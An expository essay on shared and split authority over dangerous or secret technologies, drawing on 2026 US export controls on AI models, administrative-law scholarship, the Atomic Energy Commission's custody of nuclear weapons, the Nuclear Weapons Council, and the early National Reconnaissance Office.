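# Shared and Split Authority in Bodies That Oversee Dangerous or Secret Technologies

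## Why authority over dangerous technologies is divided, and the forms it takes

Governments often give two authorities a say over one dangerous or secret technology. These may be a civilian commission and the armed forces, an intelligence agency and an air force, or two states that distrust each other. Whoever designs such an arrangement has to settle whether the weapon, pathogen or computer program may leave its makers' hands, and who decides.

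In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced AI models. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for its customers. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (CNN, 2026) reported that the government had acted after Amazon found what it believed was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. By then the White House had also asked OpenAI, a rival company, to limit its next model to a few government-approved partners. Industry leaders were unsure "who is calling the shots", according to RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls*.

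American law often creates such overlaps. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a count from Farhang and Yaver (2016) in which the average statute gives tasks to almost three executive agencies and has two or three clauses that assign the same regulatory activity to more than one actor. Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) treats both overlaps and gaps that no agency covers as choices lawmakers can make on purpose, for instance to make agencies compete. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, extended the subject to every case in which several agencies each hold part of a larger task, and argued that the main difficulty is coordination rather than waste. Their examples come mostly from fields such as food safety, banking and energy, where outsiders can watch the agencies at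 work, so applying their conclusions to weapons and espionage requires some care.

### Reasons for dividing authority

Often no single body knows enough to decide alone. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the American nuclear programme after the Second World War, had the laboratories that designed the bombs, and the armed forces had the officers who might have to use them. The expertise needed for AI testing is similarly split. The National Security Agency (NSA), the defence department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, knows how intruders break into computer networks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) specialises in assessing the models themselves. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*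 that by August 2026 the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme.

A second body can also catch what the first one misses. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore-drilling regulator that has grown lax about its safety rules, and a Coast Guard inspection that finds the fault anyway. Two bodies are also harder for an industry to win over, since its lobbyists have to persuade both. Katyal (2006), in *Internal Separation of Powers*, wanted similar checks on foreign affairs within the executive branch, including overlapping cabinet offices, mandatory review of government action by different agencies, and an impartial decision-maker to resolve their conflicts. The protection depends on the quality of the second body's own information and staff. If it reads only what the first body chooses to send, it will tend to repeat the first body's mistakes.

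In other cases authority is divided as a bargain, because neither side would accept the other's sole control. Freeman and Rossi explain the logic with a model from McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989). Suppose the President, the House and the Senate are setting emission standards for cars. Each cares about the strictness of the standard and the protection of established firms, but each wants a different mix. On a graph, the three preferred mixes form a triangle, and the deals that all three prefer to the status quo fill only part of it. An environmental agency acting alone would choose a policy outside that part, and so would a transport agency, but on the opposite side. If the two agencies share the power and have to agree, the result probably falls between their positions, where some policies are acceptable to the President, the House and the Senate.

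The same reasoning leads to a divided weapons programme when the two aims are military readiness and civilian control. But the model explains only why lawmakers would accept the bargain. Freeman and Rossi concede that it does not guarantee that the agencies will stay within the acceptable range afterwards. *The Statutory Separation of Powers* describes a related compromise, in which Congress divides a field between agencies close to the White House and agencies more independent of it, so that the President cannot control the whole field.

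Secrecy is another reason to divide authority. Courts, journalists and independent scientists normally examine what a regulator does, but when the work is secret, only a body with security clearance can check it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objected that the White House intended to keep secret the framework an NSA-led group had developed for examining AI models before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compared AI models with medicines and cars, which nobody accepts being tested in secret, but granted that a government would want to keep its knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private.

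How much has to stay secret is debatable. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have for decades published their thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption product, while the methods of assessment stayed classified. Where such publication is possible, it replaces some of the second body's oversight and probably works better, because cleared insiders often answer to the same superiors as the body they watch.

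Some divisions have no purpose. Freeman and Rossi allow that many are accidents that arise when one Congress adds powers to those an earlier one assigned. In 2007 the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over greenhouse gases from vehicles. That authority potentially overlapped with another agency's fuel-economy rules. Members of Congress may also find overlap convenient, because they can claim credit for popular decisions and blame unpopular ones on agencies they do not oversee. Divisions tend to last, whatever their origin, because committees, agencies and the agencies' clients all defend their share of the authority.

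### What division costs

Dividing authority among agencies can slow decisions. A power line across federal land may need approval from several agencies, and in 2005 Congress, frustrated by the delays, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the agencies. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but Freeman and Rossi report that it had little effect and that applicants still went through the agencies one after another. The nine signed a new agreement only in 2009, after months of negotiation. It provided for a joint review with clear timelines and a single record.

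Two bodies with similar tasks may also set up duplicate systems and still leave gaps. Fifteen federal agencies had roles in American food safety when Freeman and Rossi wrote. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had concluded in 2008 that this fragmentation led to inconsistent oversight and inefficient use of resources.

Rivalry between agencies can cause worse harm than wasted effort. Agencies compete for budgets and jurisdiction, and when they covertly investigate the same people, they may not know about each other's operations. The same auditors warned in 2009 that agencies pursuing drug traffickers had not settled their jurisdictions, which could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers.

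Dividing authority also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may make accountability within the executive less clear. With a dangerous technology, this problem is likely to arise after an accident, when each body can point to the other's approval.

Merging the two bodies is one remedy, but it may not improve efficiency, and it gives up the independent second opinion that may have been the reason for having two. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gathered functions from more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi call the gain in efficiency highly debatable, since overlapping functions survived in the new structure.

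### The forms of division

Authority over a technology is split when different bodies hold different powers over it, and shared when two bodies or officials hold the same power and must exercise it together or coordinate its use.

Authority over American workplace safety is split between an agency that writes the standards and inspects workplaces and a commission that hears the cases against employers. Coordination between the two would do harm, because the commission's impartiality depends on its distance from the inspectors. Authority over nuclear weapons has instead been split between custody and use.

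Co-directors are two people of equal rank, usually from different agencies, who jointly head one organisation. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, began in 1961 with one director from the CIA and one from the Air Force. In a dual-hat arrangement, one official holds posts in two organisations at the same time. The head of Naval Reactors, the office for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, has one post in the Navy and another in the Department of Energy.

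Two regulators with matching powers remain separate organisations, and each can act alone on the same matter. For example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce American antitrust law. Their powers don't match exactly, since the Justice Department pursues criminal penalties and the Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct.

A body with a consultation right must be consulted before a decision is made but cannot block it. For example, the EPA must ask the Secretary of Agriculture for an opinion before it issues pesticide regulations. If the Secretary replies in writing within thirty days, the EPA must publish the reply with its own response. A concurrence right is stronger because the decision requires the other body's agreement. The federal energy regulator needs the Secretary of Defense's concurrence before it authorises a liquefied-gas terminal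 that would affect military training.

The line between consultation and concurrence is less clear in practice than in the written rules. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult the federal wildlife services about major projects. An agency that disregards their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, and Freeman and Rossi conclude that the duty to consult can function as a veto. Hydropower licensing falls somewhere between the two, because the energy regulator may reject another agency's recommendation only by publishing findings that the recommendation conflicts with the law. Classifying an arrangement therefore requires knowing what happens to a body that overrides the advice it receives.

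The forms come apart most clearly in a disagreement. Suppose that body A wants to release something and body B objects.

| Form | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Split authority | The body whose powers include release decides. The other can resist only with its own powers, for example by refusing to hand over the device. |
| Co-directors | Nothing happens until one director yields or a superior decides. |
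| Dual-hat | One official weighs both organisations' interests and decides. Any remaining quarrel passes to that official's two superiors. |
| Matching powers | A can act alone, and so can B. They may issue contradictory orders unless they have agreed who takes the lead. |
| Consultation right for B | A hears B's objection and may then go ahead. |
| Concurrence of B | A cannot go ahead. |

### Six matters that any arrangement must settle

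The name of a form leaves most of an arrangement open. The detail usually stands in a charter agreement, the written terms between two agencies on who appoints, pays, decides and settles disputes. American agencies often write such terms into a memorandum of understanding. Freeman and Rossi describe these memoranda as short, often under ten pages, and generally unenforceable in court. Agencies sometimes sign one and let it languish for years, and a disgruntled partner can block it simply by refusing to cooperate. That weakness is why research on trust between organisations bears on how long shared arrangements survive. Whether the terms stand in a memorandum, a statute or a treaty, they have to cover six matters:

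1. Appointment and removal: who chooses the head of the organisation, and who can dismiss that person? Two co-directors with equal titles are not equals if one side can remove both. Turnover matters too. CAISI lost a director within days of hiring him in April 2026, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* recounts.
2. Budget: who pays, and can the payer stop paying? A body that relies on its partner for money or staff will struggle to refuse that partner for long.
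3. Access to secrets: who may see the designs, the test results and the intelligence? A 2005 agreement between the federal energy and futures regulators sets out how the first may request the second's confidential trading data, and to whom it may pass them on. Without terms of that kind a body can hold a veto and lack the facts to use it.
4. The decision itself: which body can say yes, which can say no, and does silence count as consent?
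5. Publication: who may make findings public, and can the other body delay or edit them?
6. The tie-breaker: which person or body decides when the two authorities disagree?

Officials within one government usually have a common superior who can settle their disputes. In the American executive branch this is the President, but few disputes are worth a President's time, and an official who expects no ruling from above can win by waiting. Two states have no common superior, so a disagreement between them lasts until one gives way. The people who draft their agreement therefore need to decide beforehand what happens to the technology while a disagreement is unresolved.

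## Civilian control with a military voice in nuclear weapons

The Army ran the American atomic bomb programme during the Second World War, and Congress then argued for almost a year about who should take it over. An early proposal, the May-Johnson bill, would have let serving officers sit on a part-time governing board and run the programme as its administrator and deputy. The archival note *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* records that the Army had helped to draft the bill and that Congress rejected it for giving the military too much power. The law that President Truman signed on 1 August 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge and gave the armed forces a right to be heard.

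### How the 1946 Act divided the powers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and required the President to transfer every existing atomic weapon to the Commission. The President chose the commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission could build bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

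The clause in section 6 that mattered most in the disputes that followed allowed the President to direct the Commission, "from time to time", to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required. The Commission's custody of the bombs therefore never had firm protection in law, because a President could end it by order without a vote in Congress.

A Military Liaison Committee of officers from the War and Navy Departments represented the military. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had proposed it because he wanted no "single closed door" between the Commission and the military or Congress. The quotation comes from the Pentagon's own account of these years, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The government has since declassified it with many of the numbers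 blacked out.

Section 2(c) of the Act sets out how the Committee could carry a disagreement upward:

1. The Committee decides which matters relate to military applications. The Commission must consult it on all of them, including the manufacture, use and storage of bombs, and keep it fully informed. The Committee must in turn keep the Commission informed of all atomic work in the two departments.
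2. The Committee may send the Commission written recommendations whenever it likes.
3. If the Committee concludes that something the Commission has done, plans to do or has failed to do would harm the responsibilities of either department, it may refer the matter to the Secretaries of War and the Navy.
4. If either Secretary agrees with the Committee, he may take the matter to the President. He does not need the other's support.
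5. The President decides, and his decision is final.

This is more than an ordinary consultation right, because the Committee chose the subjects and had a route of appeal to the President. Appeals could also cover failures to act, so the military could complain about delay. But the Committee had no veto. The Act did not require the Commission to wait while an appeal was pending, and it set no deadline for the President's answer.

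The Act also required that a member of the armed forces direct the Commission's division for military applications, one of its four divisions. He remained an officer, and the government supplemented his service pay to match the $14,000 a year that the other directors earned. The Commission appointed him, and he exercised only the powers it assigned to him. He could explain the Commission and the military to each other, but he was the Commission's employee and had no authority to speak for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

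### The quarrel over custody

The Army handed its bombs to the Commission in the last weeks of 1946. The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman in April 1947. He left the number of bombs blank in the written report and shocked the President by telling him aloud that there were only about 13, none of them assembled.

The services wanted the bombs back almost at once. On 12 November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. Lilienthal replied to a similar request a week later that only the President could change the arrangement. He also objected that nobody had told the Commission about a coming exercise with nuclear weapons, so it had missed the chance to send observers. The two sides were already arguing about the duty to share information little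 more than a year after it was created.

In May 1948 the commissioners and a reorganised Liaison Committee, now under a civilian chairman, met in New Mexico to debate custody of the weapons. The Committee defined custody as accounting for the weapons, guarding them, inspecting them, repairing them where possible, and making them available for training and scientific study. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. He said they needed constant testing, and the specialists who tested them also found ways to improve them. General Kenneth Nichols replied for the services that the men who would use a bomb in battle had to have handled and repaired it first. In a later memorandum he added that wherever "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", something essential may go undone because nobody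 is sure whose job it is.

The Committee's chairman, Donald Carpenter, proposed that the military hold the stockpile and the scientists have access to it. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases. The Defence Secretary, James Forrestal, then took the question to Truman on 21 July. It had followed much the same route as an appeal under the Act, from the Committee to a Secretary to the President. The timing favoured Forrestal because the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin a month earlier, and Truman had sent B-29 bombers to Europe while their bombs stayed in the United States.

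Truman sided with the Commission. On 24 July he said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities", and in August he confirmed the refusal by letter. His reasons included public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, and the world situation. Forrestal understood from him that the question might come up again after the autumn elections.

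The decision was a defeat for the military, but it affected daily work less than one might expect. Under an agreement of May 1949, service personnel did most of the inspection and maintenance at the storage sites under the Commission's supervision. At one of them, Site Baker, the Commission had eleven people and the armed forces had about 500, of whom roughly 200 were guards. The Commission did not have the staff to do the work alone and did not plan to hire them. Bradbury's technical objection was much weaker by 1950, because the military was by then doing the work he had thought was beyond it.

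### How the stockpile changed hands

In bombs of this period, the nuclear core, or capsule, was separate from the casing, explosives and electronics, and a crew inserted it before use. A bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without its capsule, so Truman could move the rest of the weapon closer to a war while keeping the capsule at home.

He used it in the summer of 1950, after the Korean War began. With the Commission's agreement, he let the military store non-nuclear assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The carrier sailed for the Mediterranean in September with eleven of them. He had already given the services 90 non-nuclear assemblies of the Mark 4 bomb for training in June. The capsules stayed in the United States with the Commission, ready to follow by air.

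The military received its first capsules in 1951. The Joint Chiefs asked Truman directly for a small number of complete weapons, and Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, learned of the request only by chance. He got an appointment at the White House on 6 April, but Truman had already decided to approve the transfer. Dean left the meeting with the impression that the President would at least consult the Commission and the State Department before any use. Truman named the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, as his personal representative for custody, and the weapons reached Guam in late June.

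The episode exposed a gap in the Act, which gave the military a formal appeal against the Commission but gave the Commission none against the military. The duty to keep the commissioners informed should have covered the Joint Chiefs' request, but there was no penalty for ignoring that duty.

Not everyone in the military wanted a quick transfer. That same spring, the Joint Chiefs rejected as "untimely" a joint proposal from the Liaison Committee and the Commission to transfer enough capsules to match the assemblies already overseas. Meanwhile, according to the Pentagon history, at least one person at the Commission had come to think of its custody as "an empty concept".

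The remaining transfers took most of two decades:

| Date | What the President approved | What the Commission kept |
|---|---|---|
| September 1952 | Military custody of weapons overseas, and of as many at home as readiness required | The rest of the stockpile |
| June 1953 | Capsules to match the non-nuclear assemblies at sea and at bases where the US alone could decide | Capsules for other overseas sites and for the home reserve |
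| December 1954 | Storage on bomber bases in the United States, with custody passing to the military | Weapons not yet dispersed |
| August 1955 | Wider dispersal, including thermonuclear weapons | Custody of every weapon above 600 kilotons, even at military bases |
| February 1959 | Military custody of all dispersed weapons | The Joint Chiefs' general reserve |

In December 1954 Eisenhower approved a plan to put about 40 per cent of the nuclear components at dispersed sites by July 1955, half overseas and half on home bases. Six months later the Joint Chiefs asked to disperse about three-quarters of the stockpile, because they expected to use most of their bombs in the first few days of a war and feared resupply would come too late. In earlier plans, the reserve that the Commission still held in 1959 had been about a quarter of the stockpile. The Pentagon history dates "final custody" to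 1966–67.

### Whether custody was a real check

The rule for weapons above 600 kilotons is the best test of civilian control, because the Commission had legal custody of bombs on military bases for three and a half years. Under procedures agreed in September 1955, it posted a small detachment to each base. The capsules had to stay in rooms that the detachment controlled, and no one could put a capsule into a bomb unless the Commission's custodian approved and was present.

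The exceptions considerably weakened civilian control. A military commander could load weapons into aircraft, without their capsules, if he judged that there was an emergency in his command, and under the agreement's terms this did not count as a transfer of custody. The custodians also relied largely on military communications to receive the Commission's orders.

A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in handing over weapons to the military. To fix this, Eisenhower approved rules in April 1956 that removed much of the remaining civilian control, and they took effect a month later. In a declared defence emergency, all finished weapons in the Commission's custody would pass to the military automatically. The commander of continental air defence or another senior commander could declare the emergency. The custodians would receive notice through military channels and release the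 weapons without waiting for the President's specific approval. In the same document, Eisenhower gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States.

The Defence Secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to the Commission in April 1956 that dual custody of dispersed weapons served no real purpose. One of his objections was that a civilian aboard a warship, even with a good cover story, might reveal to a potential enemy what the ship was carrying. In June 1956 the Commission replaced its civilian custodians on ships and transport aircraft with military officers acting on its behalf. Eisenhower extended the practice to every dispersed site in February 1957, so military officers at those sites were now responsible for guarding the Commission's bombs against unauthorised use by the military. By then dual custody no longer served a real purpose, as Wilson had argued,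 though his own department had done much to bring that about.

Civilian custody was a real check in the early years. Until 1951 the Commission held every capsule intended for operational use, and Truman's refusal in 1948 kept them out of military hands during the Berlin crisis. The eleven people at Site Baker could not have stopped 500 servicemen by force, but an officer who took a capsule without an order from the President would have been openly breaking the law. The check worked because civilian custodians held a part that the bomb needed and only the President could tell them to release it. The 1956 emergency rules ended the President's sole power to order a release, and the use of military custodians ended civilian possession of the capsules.

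A case from the 1960s suggests that the size of a detachment matters less than what it controls. National Guard units, which belong to the states, operated more than half of the active air-defence sites in the continental United States, some of which had nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. The Guardsmen were not Defence Department employees and could not legally have custody of the warheads. A federal detachment at each site therefore controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. The two-key system for missiles in Britain relied on a similar principle.

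Changes in technology would have made the Commission's position harder to hold anyway. By the late 1950s some weapons had sealed cores, which a custodian could not store apart from the weapon. Missiles and air-defence weapons also had to be ready within minutes. Peter Feaver's history of civilian control, *Guarding the guardians*, treats decisions about where a weapon is deployed and its state of alert as operational. Once thousands of weapons were at bases around the world, the armed forces were bound to make many such decisions themselves.

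The President still approved the number of weapons and, for the largest ones, the countries they could go to. In 1952 Truman declined to send non-nuclear components to some of the places the Joint Chiefs had requested, because he did not want to widen the area of risk. The Pentagon history adds that the military had answered to a civilian Secretary of Defense since 1947. That is a fair reply to the fear of generals acting on their own. But the Secretary was responsible for military readiness and had good reason to want the weapons close to the bombers. The Commission's loss of custody removed the second opinion of a civilian body outside the chain of command.

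### The Nuclear Weapons Council

The split between making weapons and holding them remains. The Commission's weapons work eventually passed to the Department of Energy, and in 2000 to a separately organised agency within it, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA designs, builds and maintains the warheads. The Defence Department sets the requirements for them, builds the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and has custody of the finished weapons.

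Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1986 to coordinate the Defence and Energy Departments' work on nuclear weapons. Under section 179 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, five of its six members come from the Defence Department: the under secretaries for acquisition, research and policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the head of Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike. The sixth is the Energy Department's Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Council must meet at least every three months.

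The acquisition under secretary is normally the chair. The NNSA's head takes over when the subject is mainly the Energy Department's concern, but the members decide by majority vote whether it is, and the Defence Department has five of the six votes. Until Congress repealed the provision in December 2025, the Secretary of Energy could also name an acting staff director if that post, which is reserved for a Defence Department official, had been empty for more than six months. The department that makes the weapons is now in the minority on the body that coordinates them, a reversal of the balance of 1946. However, four of the six members are civilians, so this is more a shift between departments than a return to military control.

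The Council influences the NNSA mainly through the budget. The Secretary of Energy sends the Council the agency's draft request, and the Council decides whether the money is adequate for the Defence Department's nuclear objectives. If it is, the Council confirms this in writing. If not, it lists the funding levels and projects that would make the request adequate. Under section 6289 of the same title, the Secretary must attach that list, with any comments, to the request that goes to the White House budget office, and later send a copy to Congress. The Council then reviews the Energy Department's whole budget for certification.

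The law also makes the Council responsible for "coordinating and approving" the NNSA's annual budget proposals, but the procedure for an inadequate request implies that the Secretary may submit it without the Council's agreement. The practical consequence for the Secretary is that the White House and Congress will see what the Council wanted and how far the request fell short.

Section 179 provides no tie-breaker. Members who disagree with a budget assessment must explain their reasons in writing, and Congress receives the explanation with the report. The head of Strategic Command separately assesses the President's budget, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must forward that assessment to Congress unchanged. These rules keep a majority from hiding a dispute but do not resolve it. A dispute that the members cannot settle would have to go to their two Secretaries and, if they too disagree,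 to the President, though the section, unlike the 1946 Act, does not describe that path.

Congress expanded the Council's role in the defence act of December 2025. In *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, Liang (2026) notes that the Council used to review only the NNSA's plans and budget, and now also reviews those of the military departments. This corrects an imbalance, at least on paper, because a delay to either a missile or its warhead can disrupt the other's schedule. The act also left the Council to set the number of nuclear-armed, sea-launched cruise missiles that the Pentagon must deliver by September 2032, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*

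### What reviewers found

Auditors have mostly criticised how the two departments work together. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, found that the Council was still operating under a 1997 memorandum of agreement that no longer described its work, and that budget officials from the two departments were missing too many meetings of its support committees. Exchange Monitor's *DoD-NNSA Collaboration Can Be Improved, GAO Finds* explained that the Council might struggle to deal with unexpected budget questions as a result. Both departments generally agreed with the findings, and Inside Defense reported that they intended to update the memorandum.

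A 2022 GAO report found a larger gap. The Defence Department and the NNSA had each begun to manage risks better within their own programmes, but they had no joint process for finding and handling risks that affected both. Each could therefore manage its own work well and still be surprised by a delay in the other's. In December 2022 Congress made the Council responsible for coordinating such work, and in 2025 it changed "coordinating" to "overseeing".

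Spending is hard to track even within the NNSA. The contractors who run its eight sites record costs in different ways, and GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) reported that Congress had trouble seeing the total cost of the weapons programmes. The Energy Department and the NNSA had generally agreed with GAO's 19 earlier recommendations on the subject. By July 2025 they had made progress on 11, but 17 were still open. The Council, which has to judge whether the budget request is adequate, presumably faces some of the same difficulty.

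Congress set up a panel under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had led Strategic Command. In March 2014, Augustine said the "NNSA experiment" of a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department had failed, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014). Exchange Monitor reported that he told Congress the agency had lost the trust of its customers in the Defence Department, who no longer believed it could deliver weapons and facilities on time and within budget. The panel's final report that November made 19 recommendations.

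Much of this was a complaint about the relationship between the NNSA and its parent department, and it does not prove that separating the makers of weapons from their users was a mistake. It does show that the separation depends on the NNSA keeping up, because the Defence Department can set requirements but cannot build a warhead itself.

Mies (2016) attributed the trouble to a lack of attention from senior leaders. He testified that nuclear weapons had become "orphans" in both the executive branch and Congress since the Cold War. The panel wanted the President to adopt new ways of directing the whole enterprise, and the NNSA began addressing a number of the panel's concerns. *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (National Academies, 2020), by a follow-up panel, found that the situation had improved and pointed to the renewed emphasis on a strong deterrent in the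 government's 2018 nuclear policy review.

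## Two agencies running one spy satellite office

The Defence and Energy Departments meet in the Nuclear Weapons Council, but each keeps its own staff and does its own work. In 1961, the CIA and the US Air Force tried a closer arrangement, placing their spy satellites under one secret organisation, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), with a director from each side. They replaced its charter agreement three times in the next four years.

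The government has declassified two official histories of the period. Perry finished *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program 1960-1965* in 1969, working from the NRO staff's files. He had no access to the CIA's internal correspondence, and he usually finds the NRO's arguments stronger. Haines, the NRO's own historian, wrote *National Reconnaissance Office*, a shorter account for the public.

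### Corona before the charters

The partnership began in November 1954, when President Eisenhower approved the U-2, a plane that could photograph the Soviet Union from high altitude, and gave its development to the CIA. Richard Bissell ran the project with an Air Force officer, Osmond Ritland. Bissell reported directly to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and could pay the manufacturer, Lockheed, from secret funds, bypassing the usual procurement rules. He and Ritland told Lockheed what the plane had to achieve and left the engineering to the company, which had it flying within ten months.

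In 1958 the two men used the same methods for Corona, a satellite that photographed the ground on film and sent the film back to earth in a capsule. The Air Force already had a larger satellite programme, later called Samos, but its existence was public. Some officers feared that Eisenhower's policy of keeping space for peaceful purposes would end it, and that only a secret programme would survive. The CIA bought Corona's cameras and controlled the programme's security, including who could know about it. The Air Force launched the satellites, recovered the capsules and paid about 90 per cent of the cost.

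Perry found no single document that set out this division of labour. Bissell later said that he and Ritland worked it out as they went along, made decisions jointly, and settled problems between contractors at a monthly meeting with the suppliers. Few people were involved, and they had little to fight over yet because Corona failed on ten flights in a row. By the summer of 1960 Bissell was defending the program to the President almost alone. The Air Force recovered the first film in August.

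Days later the National Security Council took Samos away from the regular Air Force commands and put it under the Secretary of the Air Force. In practice the Under Secretary, Joseph Charyk, was in charge. He wanted a single national satellite programme in the long run, and he and Bissell trusted each other.

### September 1961: two directors

The histories give different reasons for putting the partnership in writing. According to Haines, President Kennedy's science adviser had doubts about a new Corona camera in mid-1961, and Colonel Lee Battle, the Air Force's project director, cancelled its first flight. Bissell's technical assistant, Eugene Kiefer, protested that the Air Force had no authority to do this. Bissell spoke to Charyk, who had the launch put back on the schedule. Two presidential advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, then urged the agencies to clarify who was responsible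 for what.

In Perry's account, Charyk's main trouble was inside the Defence Department, where the Army and the Navy wanted control of their own satellites. Charyk asked the new Defence Secretary, Robert McNamara, for firmer authority over all of them. Both pressures probably played a part.

Charyk's draft of August 1961 made Bissell the director and Charyk his deputy. He reasoned that one person could run everything only under a dual-hat arrangement, in which a senior CIA official also held a post in the Defence Department and had real authority in both organisations. McNamara signed the draft but seems to have had second thoughts about giving the CIA so much authority. The White House had also lost confidence in Bissell after the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's failed invasion of Cuba that April. The CIA did not want Charyk in charge of its satellites. Dulles suggested that Bissell and Charyk direct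 the office jointly, and they accepted, although both had said that a single head would be better.

The agreement of 6 September 1961 covered every American spy satellite and reconnaissance overflight. The earlier understanding had applied only to Corona and to Argon, a mapping satellite, according to a declassified NRO paper. The new office's own budget came through the Air Force, which also supplied the rockets and bases and recovered the capsules. The CIA handled research, contracts and security. It also kept control of tasking, the choice of what a satellite photographs and when. Charyk directed the Defence Department's field operations and Bissell directed the CIA's.

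Neither history mentions a rule for breaking a tie between the co-directors. The office reported to the Secretary of Defense, so a deadlock would presumably have gone to him. No deadlock arose while Bissell was there. The 5412 Group, a White House committee that advised Kennedy on overflights, still refused to ratify the agreement because it thought the programme too important for divided management. But the Group would not accept Bissell as sole director, and the CIA's middle managers would not accept Charyk.

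Bissell left the CIA early in 1962, about six months after the signing. Dulles had left before him, and John McCone was now Director of Central Intelligence, running the CIA and coordinating the other intelligence agencies. Under McCone, the CIA divided Bissell's job and gave much of the satellite work to Herbert Scoville, who had less authority than Bissell and no comparable friendship with Charyk. Haines reports that Scoville sent subordinates to NRO meetings, where they could decide very little.

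### May 1962: one director with two superiors

The two sides began negotiating a replacement agreement while Bissell was still in office. On 17 January 1962 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, sent McCone a proposed text. Gilpatric offered in his covering note (Department of Defense, *National Reconnaissance Program*, 1962) to discuss it that same day, perhaps at McCone's house on his way home. They did not settle on a text until May.

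The Defence Department wanted one office to manage everything, under an assistant to McNamara who would act for both agencies. The CIA's counter-draft, returned in March, proposed an office that would plan and monitor while each agency managed its own satellites. It also required the CIA to agree to scheduling decisions. In April the CIA repeated that requirement for its own projects and also demanded a veto over planning for future programmes. Charyk rejected the veto. The final text required the director to act in "coordination with" the CIA on schedules and advance planning, which gave the agency a right to be consulted instead of the right of approval it had sought.

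The agreement of 2 May 1962 created a single director, which met the 5412 Group's objection. Charyk, whom McCone called "uniquely qualified", got the post. He was responsible to both McNamara and McCone, who would also decide, project by project, which agency controlled a satellite in flight. The CIA continued to manage its existing programmes, set the security policy and awarded all the secret contracts, including those for Air Force satellites. Only the President could overrule McNamara or McCone if they disagreed.

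Haines and Perry disagree about who controlled the money under the agreement. Haines writes that it gave the NRO control of all reconnaissance spending, including the CIA's share. According to Perry's summary, the CIA was to fund the programmes it managed, although the director was responsible for the budget as a whole. Charyk and the CIA evidently read the text differently too, because they spent the rest of the year fighting over it.

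The dispute over contracts for Gambit, a new Air Force satellite for close-up photographs, shows how the agreement worked in practice. The CIA was supposed to handle the secret contracts with Eastman Kodak and General Electric, and it agreed to place a procurement officer with the Air Force team in Los Angeles. The team held back its own funds and waited for the CIA to commit the money. By 11 September the companies had used up their funds, and one vital contract was still unsigned. Scoville did not want the job. He argued that if the Air Force used the CIA's special spending powers widely, Congress and the budget office would start to examine them. His fear was reasonable, but the agreement had already assigned the work to the CIA. McCone accepted the work in October, after meeting with Charyk.

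Tasking caused a similar argument. Charyk wanted to move mission planning and target programming to a control centre in the Pentagon, close to his staff. McCone firmly opposed the centre, then agreed to it almost at once. The centre was ready in early January 1963 but took over operations only in April.

McCone's changes of mind also damaged relations between Scoville and Charyk, who had to make the agreement work. Several times in 1962, Scoville settled a minor issue with Charyk but had to withdraw his consent when McCone rejected the settlement. Charyk, who apparently did not know the reason, decided that Scoville was unreliable, while Scoville thought Charyk was a hypocrite. By late October they refused to speak to each other. McCone's indecision did much to cause this quarrel, though the quarrel itself may look like the source of the trouble.

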